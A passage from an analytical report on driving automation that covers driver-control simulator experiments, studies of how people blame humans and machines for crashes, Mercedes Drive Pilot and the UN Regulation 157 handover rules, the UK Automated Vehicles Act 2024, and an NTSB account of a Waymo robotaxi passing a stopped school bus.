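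A later survey complicates the case against the name "Autopilot". In 2022 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety asked about 600 regular users of three Level 2 systems whether they were comfortable treating their cars as self-driving. Forty-two percent of Autopilot users said they were, compared with only 12 percent of those with Nissan's ProPILOT Assist and 53 percent of those with General Motors' Super Cruise, a name that doesn't suggest the car drives itself. Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, and this experience may persuade them more than any name could. However, General Motors does not rely on drivers to understand what the system can do. Super Cruise uses a camera to monitor the driver's face and will not switch on outside the roads that the company has mapped for it.

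## Experiments on who feels in control and who gets the blame

Surveys of Autopilot and Super Cruise users record what drivers believe about their cars, but not whether they steer in time when the car makes a mistake. McGee knew that driving was his job, and he still bent down for his phone. To compare a driver's sense of control with what the driver does, researchers need to measure both during the same few minutes, which is safest in a simulator.

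In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of dividing the steering between driver and software, using 24 drivers aged 23 to 36 at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands. In haptic shared control, the driver and the software turn the wheel at the same time, and the driver feels the software's force through it. In traded control, the software steers until the driver twists the wheel, after which the driver steers alone.

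### A motorcyclist in the way

The participants wore a virtual reality headset and held a motorised steering wheel, but had no pedals. The simulated car kept to 50 km/h on 1.4 km of rural road with slower traffic ahead and oncoming vehicles, so participants had to overtake repeatedly. Each person drove once by hand and then eight times with the software, four times in each mode, in random order. Each drive took about 100 seconds.

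On each of those eight drives, the software failed without warning. It followed a pre-recorded path that cut across a motorcyclist, and the car would have hit the motorcyclist if the driver had done nothing. The researchers had told everyone beforehand that the system might cause collisions and that they needed to intervene when it behaved unsafely. Under traded control, a twist of 0.2 newton metres on the steering wheel, roughly the pull of a small apple hanging from the rim, was enough to switch the software off. The software began to take the wheel back one second after the driver eased off.

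Drivers did worse with traded control. They reacted to the failure 1.33 standard deviations later, and their strongest push on the wheel was 0.57 standard deviations harder. They also took over less often, by 1.37 standard deviations, and came closer to hitting the motorcyclist, as their time to collision was 0.35 standard deviations shorter. The researchers found no difference in how smoothly the car moved, how often drivers reversed the steering, how far they strayed from the software's path or how much they resisted it.

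The two largest differences may partly reflect how they were measured, because the researchers had to define a reaction and a takeover differently in each mode. Under shared control, they counted the moment when the driver's force opposed the software's, and a driver may produce some opposing force just by holding the wheel still. Under traded control, they counted the moment when the driver's force switched the software off. The time to collision doesn't depend on these definitions, so it is better evidence that shared control was safer here, though the effect is much smaller.

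### Turning meaningful human control into a score

The two conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing, are too abstract to measure directly. George and colleagues therefore started from four properties that Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and others had derived from these conditions in 2022. First, the system must have clear moral and technical limits on where it may operate. Second, the human and the software must have compatible pictures of the situation and of each other. Third, the human must have the ability and authority to control the outcome. Fourth, it must be possible to link what the system does to a person who knows they are responsible.

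The researchers left out the limits, which were identical in both modes, and turned the other three properties into five statements. After every drive, participants rated these statements and two more about safety and trust from 1 to 10. The researchers had predicted which behaviour should go with each of the five ratings.

| What the driver rated | Behaviour expected with a higher rating | What the data showed |
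|---|---|---|
| I had sufficient control | Faster reactions, less force, fewer steering reversals, smoother driving, more time to collision | *Slower* reactions (slope 0.24, p = 0.014); no link with the rest |
| The car understood my intentions | Less fighting over the wheel, fewer takeovers | Less fighting (slope −0.34, p = 0.001); no link with takeovers |
| I understood the car's behaviour | Less fighting, fewer reversals | No link |
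| We were working towards the same goal | Less fighting, less force, fewer reversals, fewer takeovers | No link |
| I felt responsible for the driving | More takeovers, more straying from the software's path | No link |

Only one of the fifteen predictions held. Participants felt more understood by the car when the wheel resisted them less. This is odd, because the car followed a fixed path whatever the driver did and so could not understand anybody's intentions. The researchers acknowledge this, but suggest that carmakers could submit such assessments to regulators as evidence of safety. A carmaker could then improve its score by softening the steering, without making the software any more responsive to the driver's reasons, which is what the tracking condition concerns.

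Drivers who reacted later also felt more in control. This may be a fluke, since fifteen tests at the usual 5 percent threshold will produce at least one false positive about half the time. If the link is real, drivers who felt in control may have become complacent and paid less attention. George and colleagues doubt this, because shared control produced both quicker reactions and higher ratings for control. But their analysis had adjusted for the mode, so complacency could still explain the link within each mode. They also suggest that drivers who react late have to swerve more, which makes them feel more in control. Participants gave their ratings after the drive, so the experiment cannot show whether the feeling or the late reaction came first.

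It was also a weak test of complacency. The participants knew that the software might fail, it failed on every drive, and they spent only about 14 minutes at the wheel, whereas Vasquez had completed her loop 73 times. The questionnaire also could not detect mode confusion, because a driver who is wrong about who is steering will still report that he understands the car. Traded control could well cause such confusion, since control can switch twice within seconds, and several participants described the effort of readjusting after an abrupt takeover. A better test would pause the simulation, ask the driver who is steering, and check the answer against the log.

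### When the driver and the software both fail

A driver's own sense of control has little influence on what other people think after a crash. In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), Awad, Levine and colleagues asked people to judge invented crashes in which a car with a main driver and a standby driver killed a pedestrian. Either driver could be a human or a machine. When the main driver was on a safe course and the standby driver wrongly swerved, people blamed the standby driver, with no significant difference between a human (53 points out of 100) and a machine (50).

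In other stories the main driver headed for the pedestrian and the standby driver did nothing, so both had made a mistake. The human got about 17 points more blame than the machine in a study of 786 people, and about 13 points more in a second study, where 382 people judged shared control. The machine got less blame when it shared control with a human. A fully autonomous car got 76 points for failing to swerve, a machine with a human on standby got 60, and a machine on standby for a human got 49. Participants rated the humans and machines as equally competent, so low expectations of the machine do not explain the gap in blame between human and machine. That gap disappeared in a third study, where the car had to hit either one pedestrian or five.

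Awad and colleagues predicted that juries would be too lenient with the makers of such cars, and recommended national safety rules instead of relying on lawsuits. The Key Largo jury did put most of the fault on the driver, but it also punished Tesla after hearing that warnings had been ignored for three months. The short stories in these experiments contained no such evidence.

People might blame the human more because they overestimate what a driver can do in the last seconds. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (2022), Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues tested this with 238 people recruited online. In each story, a car that has been driving itself without trouble for a long time suddenly asks its driver, Robyn, to take over, and crashes when Robyn fails to. Depending on the story, Robyn has been paying full attention, using the car's entertainment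 system, or thinking about dinner or a holiday.

The participants understood that distraction makes a driver less able to take over, but this hardly affected whom they blamed. On a 100-point scale, the researchers estimated that blame was about 65 points lower for the car than for Robyn, and about 56 points lower for the manufacturer. For each point lower that participants rated Robyn's ability, they blamed her an estimated 0.07 points less, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Even at the top of the margin of error (0.23), a driver rated 50 points less able would receive only about 12 points less blame.

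People can be at fault for losing the ability to avoid a crash. We blame a drunk driver who cannot brake in time, for example, because he got drunk. Beckers and colleagues' view that blame should not exceed the driver's ability to avoid the crash is therefore too simple. Many participants reasoned in this way, saying that Robyn had agreed to supervise the car and had not done so. That reasoning is fair when the driver chose to read the news. It is weaker when the driver's mind wandered, which few people can prevent when they watch a machine for long enough, yet participants blamed the two about equally. They also put most of the blame on Robyn when Robyn had been paying full attention. Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone fits these judgments better than it fits the crashes at Tempe or Key Largo.

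### Passengers who had no steering wheel

People still put some of the blame for a crash on the person inside a self-driving car that has no controls. *Not in Control, but Liable?* (Zhai, Wang and Liu, 2024) reports seven experiments with 2,668 people in China and South Korea. All the participants read about a car that injures a pedestrian. The person inside was the owner of a fully automated car, a passenger in a robotaxi, or a passenger in an ordinary taxi. The automated cars had no steering wheel or pedals. In most of the experiments, participants divided ten points of responsibility between that person and either the taxi driver or the companies behind the automated car.

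Pooling five of the experiments, Zhai and colleagues found that participants assigned the owner 1.07 standard deviations more responsibility than the ordinary taxi passenger, and the robotaxi passenger 0.67 more than the ordinary taxi passenger. The ordinary taxi passenger is a good comparison because people don't expect that person to answer for the driver's mistakes. The pattern also held when participants rated each party separately, and when they imagined themselves as the passenger. South Korean participants gave the occupants 0.79 points more responsibility than Chinese participants did, but ranked them in the same order.

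Participants rated all three occupants' control over the car about the same, so perceived control does not appear to explain the extra responsibility they assigned to users of driverless cars. They did think these users should have foreseen that such a crash might happen, and this belief statistically accounted for roughly 40 to 45 percent of the extra responsibility. However, participants answered the questions about foresight after assigning responsibility, so some may have been justifying a judgement they had already made.

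The robotaxi passenger also seems no better able to foresee a crash than the taxi passenger, since both know that cars sometimes hit people. Participants seem to have regarded a ride in a driverless car as a gamble with other people's safety. If so, the blame may fade as robotaxis become ordinary. The blame also depended on being in the car. In one experiment, the car crashed on its way to pick the person up, and participants held the robotaxi customer no more responsible than the taxi customer, though they still held the owner of a private car more responsible than either.

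Some passengers expect this blame. One person interviewed for *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) thought the passenger might bear responsibility for a crash because "the autonomous car follows my instructions". This reasoning treats choosing a destination as directing the driving.

Professionals may judge themselves in the same way. For *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions*, Yamazoe and Yamaguchi (2026) surveyed 34 staff at a fire station in Himeji, Japan. They asked the staff to imagine self-driving ambulances in which nobody has to touch the wheel or pedals, and to name the party most responsible for a crash.

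| Most responsible for a crash | Ordinary driving | Emergency driving |
|---|---|---|
| The crew on board | 21 (61.8%) | 19 (55.9%) |
| The driving system or its maker | 8 (23.5%) | 9 (26.5%) |
| The fire department | 5 (14.7%) | 6 (17.6%) |

The staff trusted the ambulance less in emergencies, but 30 of the 34 held the same party responsible both times. Those who named the crew both times gave it about 85 percent of the responsibility. One person wrote that they would not use automated driving if the driver could be held responsible. The survey is tiny and did not describe the crash, so some respondents may have assumed that the crew could have stepped in. Still, it suggests that people can feel responsible for a vehicle because of their job, whether or not they control it.

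### What happens to the maker's share

Across the lower levels of automation, Zhai, Wang and Liu (2023), in *Human and machine drivers*, found that people hold the human less responsible as automation increases, partly because they think that person has less control. Zhai and colleagues also describe an experiment in which Bennett and colleagues offered participants six parties to blame, including the manufacturer, the programmer and the government. As automation increased, more people blamed the manufacturer and fewer blamed the driver. About a third still blamed the driver of a fully automated car, though the question had called that person a driver.

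The same shift occurs outside cars. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, a 2026 experiment, about 300 people judged legal decisions made with varying amounts of help from AI. As the AI did more, the responsibility they assigned to the human fell from 5.56 to 3.87 on a seven-point scale, while the responsibility they assigned to the AI rose from 1.99 to 4.76.

Most of these experiments did not offer governments as an answer, so there is much less evidence on them. Yamazoe and Yamaguchi cite a 2016 study by Jamy Li and others, who found that people put more responsibility on both the manufacturer and the government when an autonomous car caused a crash than when a human driver did. The NTSB listed Arizona's weak oversight as a contributing factor in the Tempe crash, but someone who reads a story that never mentions a regulator is unlikely to think of oversight.

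A different problem arises when participants can blame the machine itself. Beckers's group let them blame both the car and its maker, and Awad's group averaged the blame given to the two. A court cannot fine a car, but *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows why adding the car's share to the maker's would be a mistake. In the study, 199 Americans acted as jurors in cases involving generative AI, such as a faked kidnapping and a loss of data. They divided the fault between the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI itself. Then they learned that an AI cannot legally be at fault, and divided it again.

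Thirty-six percent had blamed the AI. Some of that blame then went to the user or the victim in 27 to 73 percent of the cases where a juror had blamed the AI, depending on how Nguyen and colleagues calculated it. This range is too wide to say how common the effect is, and nobody in these cases was driving. Still, the shift means that experiments that let people blame the car may underestimate how much blame a jury would put on the driver or even the pedestrian.

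### From invented crashes to the road

Nearly all the evidence on blame comes from people who spent a few minutes considering a hypothetical crash. *When both human and machine drivers make mistakes* (Zhai, Gao and colleagues, 2023) checked this kind of evidence against a real case by analysing public comments on the Tempe crash and then testing variations of it as written scenarios. With both methods, people held the safety driver more responsible than the company, though they still held the company partly responsible. The experiments are therefore probably right about which party people blame more. The size of the difference is less certain, since people who comment on a crash may already have read who the police think is to blame.

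Real crashes also offer some evidence of complacency. *Characteristics of media-reported road traffic crashes involving low-level automated vehicles in China* covers press reports from 2015 to August 2025. Distracted driving was a factor in 28.7 percent of crashes involving cars with low-level automation, compared with 9.8 percent for other vehicles. But speeding was also more common in the automated cars' crashes (24.0 percent compared with 13.1 percent), so their drivers may take more risks in general. Reporters may also be more likely to mention distraction when a car was steering itself.

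If blame made drivers more careful, there would be a practical case for it even where it is unfair. Carmakers rely on a similar effect when they remind drivers that they are responsible. In the Delft simulator, participants felt highly responsible in both modes, but those who felt more responsible did not take over more often. Under shared control, they reacted slightly later, if anything, though this result came from an unplanned analysis. With only 24 participants, nearly all of whom gave high ratings, the experiment may have been too small to detect a benefit.

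Trent Victor and colleagues had tested the question in real cars on a test track, in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018). Their participants supervised a highly reliable car for half an hour, until the vehicle in front pulled out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a rubbish bag that the automation would not avoid. Of 76 drivers, 21 (28 percent) hit the object while looking at it. Neither reminders to keep watching the road nor explicit instructions about the system's limits and the driver's responsibility prevented this. The reminders had kept these drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, so inattention was not the main problem. The drivers expected the car to deal with the obstacle, as McGee said he had expected Autopilot to stop for a parked car. Some may also have assumed that nothing on a test track could hurt them.

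## Cars that hand the driving back: Mercedes Drive Pilot and the British user-in-charge

The drivers in Victor's track test had to watch the road, and more than a quarter still hit the obstacle. Conditional automation (SAE Level 3) removes that duty until the car issues a transition demand. Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, the best-known system of this kind, went on sale in Germany in 2022 and in late 2023 in the United States, where it was the only Level 3 system private buyers could get.

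### What Drive Pilot allowed

Mercedes offered Drive Pilot on two expensive saloons, the S-Class and the electric EQS. It let the person at the wheel watch a film, but only within set limits. In America it worked only on certain highways in Nevada and California, by day, in good weather, with readable lane markings and at up to 40 mph, according to Dnistran in *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*. Buyers needed the right hardware and a subscription costing $2,500 a year. Mercedes later raised the system's top speed to 95 km/h (59 mph), but only in Germany, the company told Carscoops.

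People outside the car cannot easily tell whether it is driving itself, so a police officer who sees a driver watching a film cannot know whether the driver is breaking the law. To show when the car is driving itself, Mercedes uses turquoise lights in the headlamps, tail lamps and door mirrors. It chose turquoise because other vehicle lights and traffic signals do not use it, though other road users first have to learn what the colour means. In December 2023 the company announced that California had approved the lights for test cars, and that Nevada had approved them for customers' cars from the 2026 model year.

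The American magazine Road & Track reported in 2022 that Mercedes would accept legal responsibility for the car while Drive Pilot was on, an unusual position. WardsAuto describes Level 3 as automation in which the vehicle itself assumes that responsibility, though in practice a person or company must bear it.

A carmaker's promise to pay for a crash does not stop the police from charging the driver. The promise also changed less in Germany than it may seem, because German law already makes a car's registered keeper liable to victims without proof of fault, the keeper's insurer pays, and the manufacturer is liable for defects. Since 2017, German law has also let the driver of a car that hands the driving back turn away from the road. The driver must still stay alert enough to respond to a transition demand, or to obvious signs that the system can no longer cope.

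### From the demand to the stop

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the technical rules for "automated lane keeping systems" such as Drive Pilot. Its first version took effect in January 2021 and capped their speed at 60 km/h. The 2023 version allows up to 130 km/h, but a car that goes faster than 60 must be able to change lanes by itself when it makes an emergency stop. The United States is not among the 57 parties the United Nations lists for the regulation, so the rules below apply to the German car.

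The system may work only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The driver must be wearing a seat belt and must switch the system on deliberately. While it is on, the car checks that the driver could take over if asked, based on at least two signs from the last 30 seconds, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or a touch on the controls. Without them, it warns the driver, and if the driver does not react within 15 seconds, it issues a transition demand. Leaving the seat for more than a second or unbuckling the belt also triggers a demand.

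If the car knows where it will leave its operational design domain, such as at a motorway exit, it must issue the demand early enough that it could still come to a complete stop before that point. For roadworks, bad weather or missing lane markings, it must issue the demand when it detects them.

| Time | What the car must do |
|---|---|
| Start of the demand | Show a visual signal with a sound or vibration, shut off films and games on its own screens, and keep driving |
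| After 4 seconds at the latest | Escalate the warning and add one that the driver can feel |
| After 10 seconds at the earliest | If the driver has not taken over, start slowing to a stop with the hazard lights on |
| At least 3 seconds later, in most cases | Start changing lanes towards a safer stopping place, if it can |
| At standstill | Switch the system off and keep the hazard lights on |

The stop is the car's minimal risk condition. The driver cannot turn the system back on without restarting the car. In a severe failure, the car may skip the ten seconds and begin to stop at once.

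If a collision is imminent, the car must brake as hard as necessary, or swerve if appropriate, without waiting for the driver to respond to a transition demand. It must also be able to stop for a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane from any speed at which it is allowed to travel. Uber's test car, by contrast, waited a second in an emergency and relied on Vasquez to intervene.

To prevent mode confusion, the system also may not hand over to another feature that keeps steering or controlling the speed, because the driver might then believe that the car is still driving itself. Automatic emergency braking must stay on, though. The car must also record the exchanges between system and driver, which can later help to establish who was driving.

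### One handover at 95 km/h

At Drive Pilot's top speed in Germany, the car covers about 26 metres a second. The table shows how far it travels during a handover at that speed, and at the original and present speed limits in the UN rules. The distances are for a car that holds its speed for the full ten seconds and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the most the regulation normally allows for this kind of stop.

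| Speed | Average takeover (2.72 s) | Ten seconds | Braking to a stop | Total if nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 45 m | 167 m | 35 m | 201 m |
| 95 km/h | 72 m | 264 m | 87 m | 351 m |
| 130 km/h | 98 m | 361 m | 163 m | 524 m |

A car travelling at 95 km/h must therefore issue the demand at least 351 metres before its motorway exit, and earlier if it is to brake more gently.

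*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants and found an average take-over time of 2.72 seconds. This was the time from a demand or a hazard until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. At that average, a typical driver takes over with more than seven seconds to spare.

Average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across groups and conditions. A car travelling at 95 km/h would come to a stop before a driver who needed 19.79 seconds responded. But that figure comes from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, and they used some of that time. Zhang and colleagues consistently found that drivers took longer when the situation was less urgent, probably because they took care to check their mirrors and adjust their seating position first.

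Takeover time also depends on what the driver was doing beforehand. In direct comparisons, holding a device such as a phone or tablet added 1.33 seconds on average, or 35 metres at 95 km/h. Reading or watching something without holding it added only 0.29 seconds. This supports letting people watch films on the car's built-in screen, which the car can switch off, but not on a phone. Zhang and colleagues recommend banning handheld devices wherever a takeover might be urgent.

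Several features of these studies make drivers look faster than they would be on a motorway. Nearly all took place in simulators, where participants expect something to happen, and most tested each person more than once. Drivers took over about a second faster the second time. The averages also left out people who never responded. The driver most likely to cause a problem is one who has fallen asleep after an hour of uneventful traffic, and an average is a poor guide to how he will respond. Zhang and colleagues warn against using their results to decide how much time is safe.

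The UN regulation provides for a driver who falls asleep. In the worst case, the driver falls asleep just after giving the car two signs of being available. The car may then take up to 30 seconds to give a warning, 15 more to demand that the driver take over and another 10 to start slowing. At 95 km/h, it would travel about 1.45 kilometres in that time, with the system driving as normal.

### Fast hands, poor driving

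Drivers may not drive well immediately after taking back control. In a 2014 simulator study by Natasha Merat and colleagues at the University of Leeds, drivers taking over from a highly automated car needed about 35 to 40 seconds to hold a steady position in the lane. A car at 95 km/h travels roughly a kilometre in that time. Unsteady steering rarely causes a crash on an empty motorway, but cars tend to hand back control at roadworks, in rain and at exits.

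More warning seems to help drivers take over better, though more slowly. Liang (2025) credits both findings to Zhang and colleagues, who showed that takeovers were slower but did not measure the quality of the driving. The evidence on quality comes from a 2015 review of 11 studies by Jonas Radlmayr and Klaus Bengler, which also concluded that a fully distracted driver needed at least seven seconds. A later review of 17 studies judged ten seconds adequate. The UN's ten seconds is therefore defensible, though on fairly little evidence.

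But the regulation does not require drivers to use all ten seconds. During a transition demand, the system can switch off as soon as the driver takes hold of the wheel and appears attentive, for example by looking mainly at the road ahead. A camera can detect where the driver is looking but not whether the driver has noticed a lorry in the next lane. In some of the studies that Zhang and colleagues reviewed, drivers with little time or a demanding task responded quickly but dangerously, braking or steering too hard.

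The ten-second rule thus protects a driver who responds slowly better than one who is startled into grabbing the wheel. If the driver does nothing, the car stops by itself, but a driver who grabs the wheel after a second and a half is in charge immediately. The regulation allows the car to weaken or ignore a driver's input that would cause an imminent collision, which covers the worst mistakes. A longer minimum overlap, with the car still helping to steer, might cover more of them. But it would also make it less clear whether the person or the car is driving, which the ban on handing over to another steering feature is meant to keep clear.

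### Why Mercedes stopped offering it

In January 2026 Mercedes confirmed that the updated S-Class would not have Drive Pilot, and called this a pause. Dnistran could not establish that month what would happen to customers who already had Drive Pilot. EVMagz expected the same decision for the EQS later in the year, which would leave none of the company's current cars with Level 3. Mercedes's announcements in November 2026 covered only systems that a human must supervise.

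A Mercedes spokesman, Tobias Mueller, said the system did not offer customers much benefit and that a better one would arrive in two or three years. The limited benefit is plausible, since the $2,500 subscription worked only below 40 mph in good weather. Mercedes also told WardsAuto that certifying Level 3 state by state in America was complex. TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* adds rising costs and supplier problems. Mercedes had ended its contract with Luminar, which made the laser sensors for Drive Pilot and later went bankrupt.

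BMW seems to have reached a similar conclusion. Autoblog's *BMW 7 Series Drops ‘Eyes-Off’ Driving as Mercedes Builds S-Class Robotaxi* (2026) reports that the updated 7 Series will replace Level 3 with a simpler and cheaper Level 2 system because of cost, legal issues and low demand. None of these reports mentions a dangerous handover, so the withdrawal is not evidence that handovers failed in practice. Drive Pilot's speed and weather limits would have prevented most difficult handovers anyway.

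The replacements do more of the driving but give the driver less freedom. Ashby (2026), in *Mercedes-Benz announces hands-free driving for Germany and the US*, reports that one of them, Hands-free Assist, works on motorways at up to 130 km/h and can overtake by itself. It is due in Germany at the end of 2026. The other, MB.Drive Assist Pro, follows a whole route through city traffic, including junctions and traffic lights. Bierenkoven, in *I Tried Mercedes' New Hands-Free Driving Tech. It Nearly Drove Me Everywhere*, reports that selected Californian owners get early access to both systems in December 2026, and the rest of the United States follows in spring 2027.

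Both are Level 2 systems, and hardware partly explains why they differ from Drive Pilot. According to WardsAuto, the new system lacks the backup steering, braking and power needed to keep driving safely after something breaks. Mercedes plans to add these for a future Level 3 system that works at up to 81 mph. Until then, customers who want to watch a film while the car drives have to accept a more limited system than customers who are willing to supervise.

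### Three legal roles in Britain

Unlike a carmaker's promise, the UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024) can protect a driver from prosecution, because it divides up the duties that the law had always given to a single driver. It applies only to cars that the government has authorised as self-driving. To qualify, a car must be able to travel safely and legally without anyone controlling it or watching the road in order to intervene. No Level 2 system can qualify, however capable it is.

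The **user-in-charge** is a person in the car who is in a position to control it but is not doing so, while an authorised feature designed for such a user is switched on. Someone watching a film in a Drive Pilot car would be one if Britain had authorised the car.

The **authorised self-driving entity** is the company, usually the manufacturer, that answers for how the car drives. It must be of good repute, have enough money, and make sure the car continues to pass the self-driving test. If the car breaks a traffic rule, the government can fine the company, or suspend or withdraw the car's authorisation. A company that gives the government false or incomplete safety information commits a crime, and a more serious one if somebody is killed or badly hurt as a result.

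The **no-user-in-charge operator** is a licensed company that oversees journeys on which nobody in the car has to be ready to drive, such as a robotaxi ride. It must detect and respond to problems during the journey. The passenger has none of the driver's duties. Using a car on the road with neither a driver nor such an operator becomes an offence punishable by up to two years in prison, or up to life if it causes a death.

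### When the user is immune

While the feature is on, the user-in-charge commits no offence that arises from the way the car drives, such as speeding, jumping a red light, or causing death by dangerous driving. For everything else, the law treats the user as the driver.

| Situation | Is the user-in-charge immune? |
|---|---|
| The car speeds or fails to signal | Yes |
| The user takes over, and something the car did earlier then leads to an offence | Yes, unless the user also drove worse than a careful and competent driver would have in the circumstances |
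| The user is drunk or has no licence | No |
| The car uses a toll road and nobody pays | No |
| The user walks away from a badly parked car | No |
| The user tampered with the car so that the feature would work where it is not authorised | No |
| The transition period has ended and the user has not taken over | No, unless the offence results from the car's failure to deal safely with this |

The second row matters most in the first seconds after a handover. The phrase "in the circumstances" allows a court to accept that someone who was reading a moment ago will not steer as well as someone who has been driving for an hour. No such case has come before the courts, so we don't know how much allowance they will make.

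The last row shows where the immunity ends. A user who sleeps through a transition demand becomes answerable for what happens after the transition period ends. The user may be charged if the car then stops as designed but blocks a lane, but keeps the immunity if the car's emergency stop fails and it carries on at full speed into a queue. Under the Act, the government must require enough time for a user to prepare and take control, signals that users with disabilities can perceive, and a second alert when the time runs out. Parliament did not fix the length of the period.

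Users who rely on the immunity in court must prove that they were the user-in-charge at the time and that the transition period had not ended. Few people could prove this from memory, so they will depend on data that the car recorded and the company may hold. The Act lets the government require companies to share such data. Tesla's handling of the Key Largo crash data is a reason to make that requirement strict.

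The user also keeps some duties before the journey. It is an offence to switch the feature on when a careful user would have seen that the car was in a dangerous state, for example with a bald tyre. A user who moves to the back seat keeps the legal duties of a driver but loses the immunity, because they no longer fit the definition of a user-in-charge.

### The insurer pays first

An earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, covers compensation for victims. It makes the insurer pay when an insured car causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer. The British law firm Shoosmiths says the 2024 Act builds on this arrangement by adding detail about who is responsible for accidents and driving offences.

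The benefit is clearest in comparison with Key Largo, where the victims waited six years for a verdict and had to prove that Autopilot's design was defective. Under the British system, the injured person claims from an insurer, and two companies that can afford the dispute argue about the software later. The insurer must also pay the insured person for injuries, so a user hurt while the car was driving itself is much better off than most American drivers injured while using Autopilot.

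The insurer can reduce the payment if the injured person was partly to blame. It owes nothing to a user if the accident happened entirely because they let the car drive itself when that was not appropriate, and the policy can exclude owners who altered the software or failed to install a safety-critical update. These rules apply only to cars on an official list of vehicles that can safely drive themselves. The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* explains that a car approved under UN Regulation 157 should normally qualify if its maker designed it for British roads, but officials decide case by case.

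### Eight restricted terms

A driver who wrongly believes that a Level 2 car is self-driving may stop watching the road, and the immunity would not protect them. The 2024 Act therefore makes it an offence to use certain terms to market a car unless the government has authorised or listed it as self-driving. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026) gives the final list: "automated", "automated driving", "autonomous", "autonomous driving", "drive autonomously", "drive itself", "driverless" and "self-driving". The restrictions also cover grammatical variants and start on 7 January 2027.

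"Automated" and "autonomous" remain legal for a single feature, as in "autonomous emergency braking", as long as the description does not suggest that the whole car drives itself. "Autopilot" is not on the list of protected terms, but a second offence covers any business communication likely to mislead people into thinking that an unauthorised car can drive itself. According to Connected Automated Driving's *New regulation to protect terms used to describe self-driving vehicles*, this offence will deal with "robotaxi" and "AI driver". It could also apply to pictures and films, which the list does not cover.

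The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC, 2025) supported the restrictions because of mode confusion. The evidence that names alone cause this confusion is mixed, as the surveys of Autopilot and Super Cruise users showed. Still, banning eight terms does little harm, and an accurate name at least does not contradict the warnings in the manual.

### What is in force

Most of the British system is not yet in operation. On 12 June 2026 the part of the Act that lets the government authorise cars was not in force, and the government had earlier set a target of the second half of 2027 for the whole system. There can be no user-in-charge without an authorised car, so nobody in Britain has the immunity yet. Even someone in a car on the 2018 list would not have it, although the insurance rules would apply.

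Robotaxis are further ahead. Rules for permits to carry passengers took effect on 15 May 2026, and a week later the government invited companies to join a pilot scheme. Simmons & Simmons wrote in July that the first services with passengers were expected before the end of the year. The government consulted until 9 September on its draft safety principles, under which self-driving vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. ITS UK, an industry association for transport technology, called the draft a sensible foundation in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026).

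### Can someone who has stopped watching be the backup?

Critics of conditional automation argue that drivers cannot be allowed to stop paying attention and also be expected to be fit to drive within seconds, probably in the conditions the software handles worst. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the general problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Automation takes over the easy work and leaves people the hard part, while giving them less practice at it. Google abandoned a system that relied on handovers after filming employees in test cars around 2013. John Krafcik, then the head of Waymo, said in 2017 that some had put on make-up or used their phones, and that one had fallen asleep.

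Makers and lawmakers reply that safety should not depend on the driver taking over, though doing so lets the journey continue. Under the UN regulation, the car must handle emergencies itself, check that the driver is available, and stop if nobody responds. The British Act also requires the car to cope with a user who does not take over, and it holds the company responsible for the driving until the transition period ends.

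Stopping in the lane works well in a traffic jam at 60 km/h, where the car needs only 35 metres to stop and the traffic behind is slow. It works less well at higher speeds. A car that stops in a live motorway lane at night is a serious hazard, even if it has followed every rule. Faster cars must be able to change lanes, but this helps only if there is a hard shoulder or another safe place to stop, and a gap in the traffic to reach it.

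The reply is weakest when the car has a severe failure. Under the UN regulation, a car that can no longer meet the requirements because of such a failure should aim to hand control back safely. In that rare case, the person watching the film is the backup. Carmakers can reduce the problem by duplicating the steering, brakes and power supply, but this is expensive, which partly explains why Level 3 has been hard to sell.

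But the same objection is stronger against the Level 2 systems replacing Drive Pilot. A person using Hands-free Assist at 130 km/h has almost nothing to do but must still notice problems without a takeover demand, while the car covers 36 metres every second. British law would give that person no immunity, because a car that somebody has to watch does not count as self-driving.

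## The remote worker's wrong answer about a school bus in Austin

A robotaxi has no driver to take over, so when its software cannot interpret something on the road, it can send a question to a remote worker. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, did this and got the wrong answer. The fullest account is the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report that the agency may revise.

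### Six vehicles on East Oltorf Street

At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus travelling west on East Oltorf Street stopped in the right-hand lane to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms, the signs that swing out from the side of a bus, were extended. The street has five lanes and nothing dividing the two directions, so oncoming traffic had to stop too. A Waymo Jaguar with nobody inside was coming the other way and was the first vehicle to stop for the bus.

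Three cars passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo's software sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went by in the lane to the Waymo's right before a worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo drove past the extended stop arms, and the car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and none hit anyone.

Shepardson (2026) reports in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* that the passing cars prompted the software's question. The NTSB gives only the order of events, but the explanation is plausible because passing traffic is some evidence that a bus is not signalling.

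| Role | Who had it |
|---|---|
| Instructing | Waymo sent the empty car down this street. Its software decided to drive on after the worker's answer removed the reason to wait. |
| Supervising | Nobody watched the whole drive. The worker looked at one scene to answer one question. |
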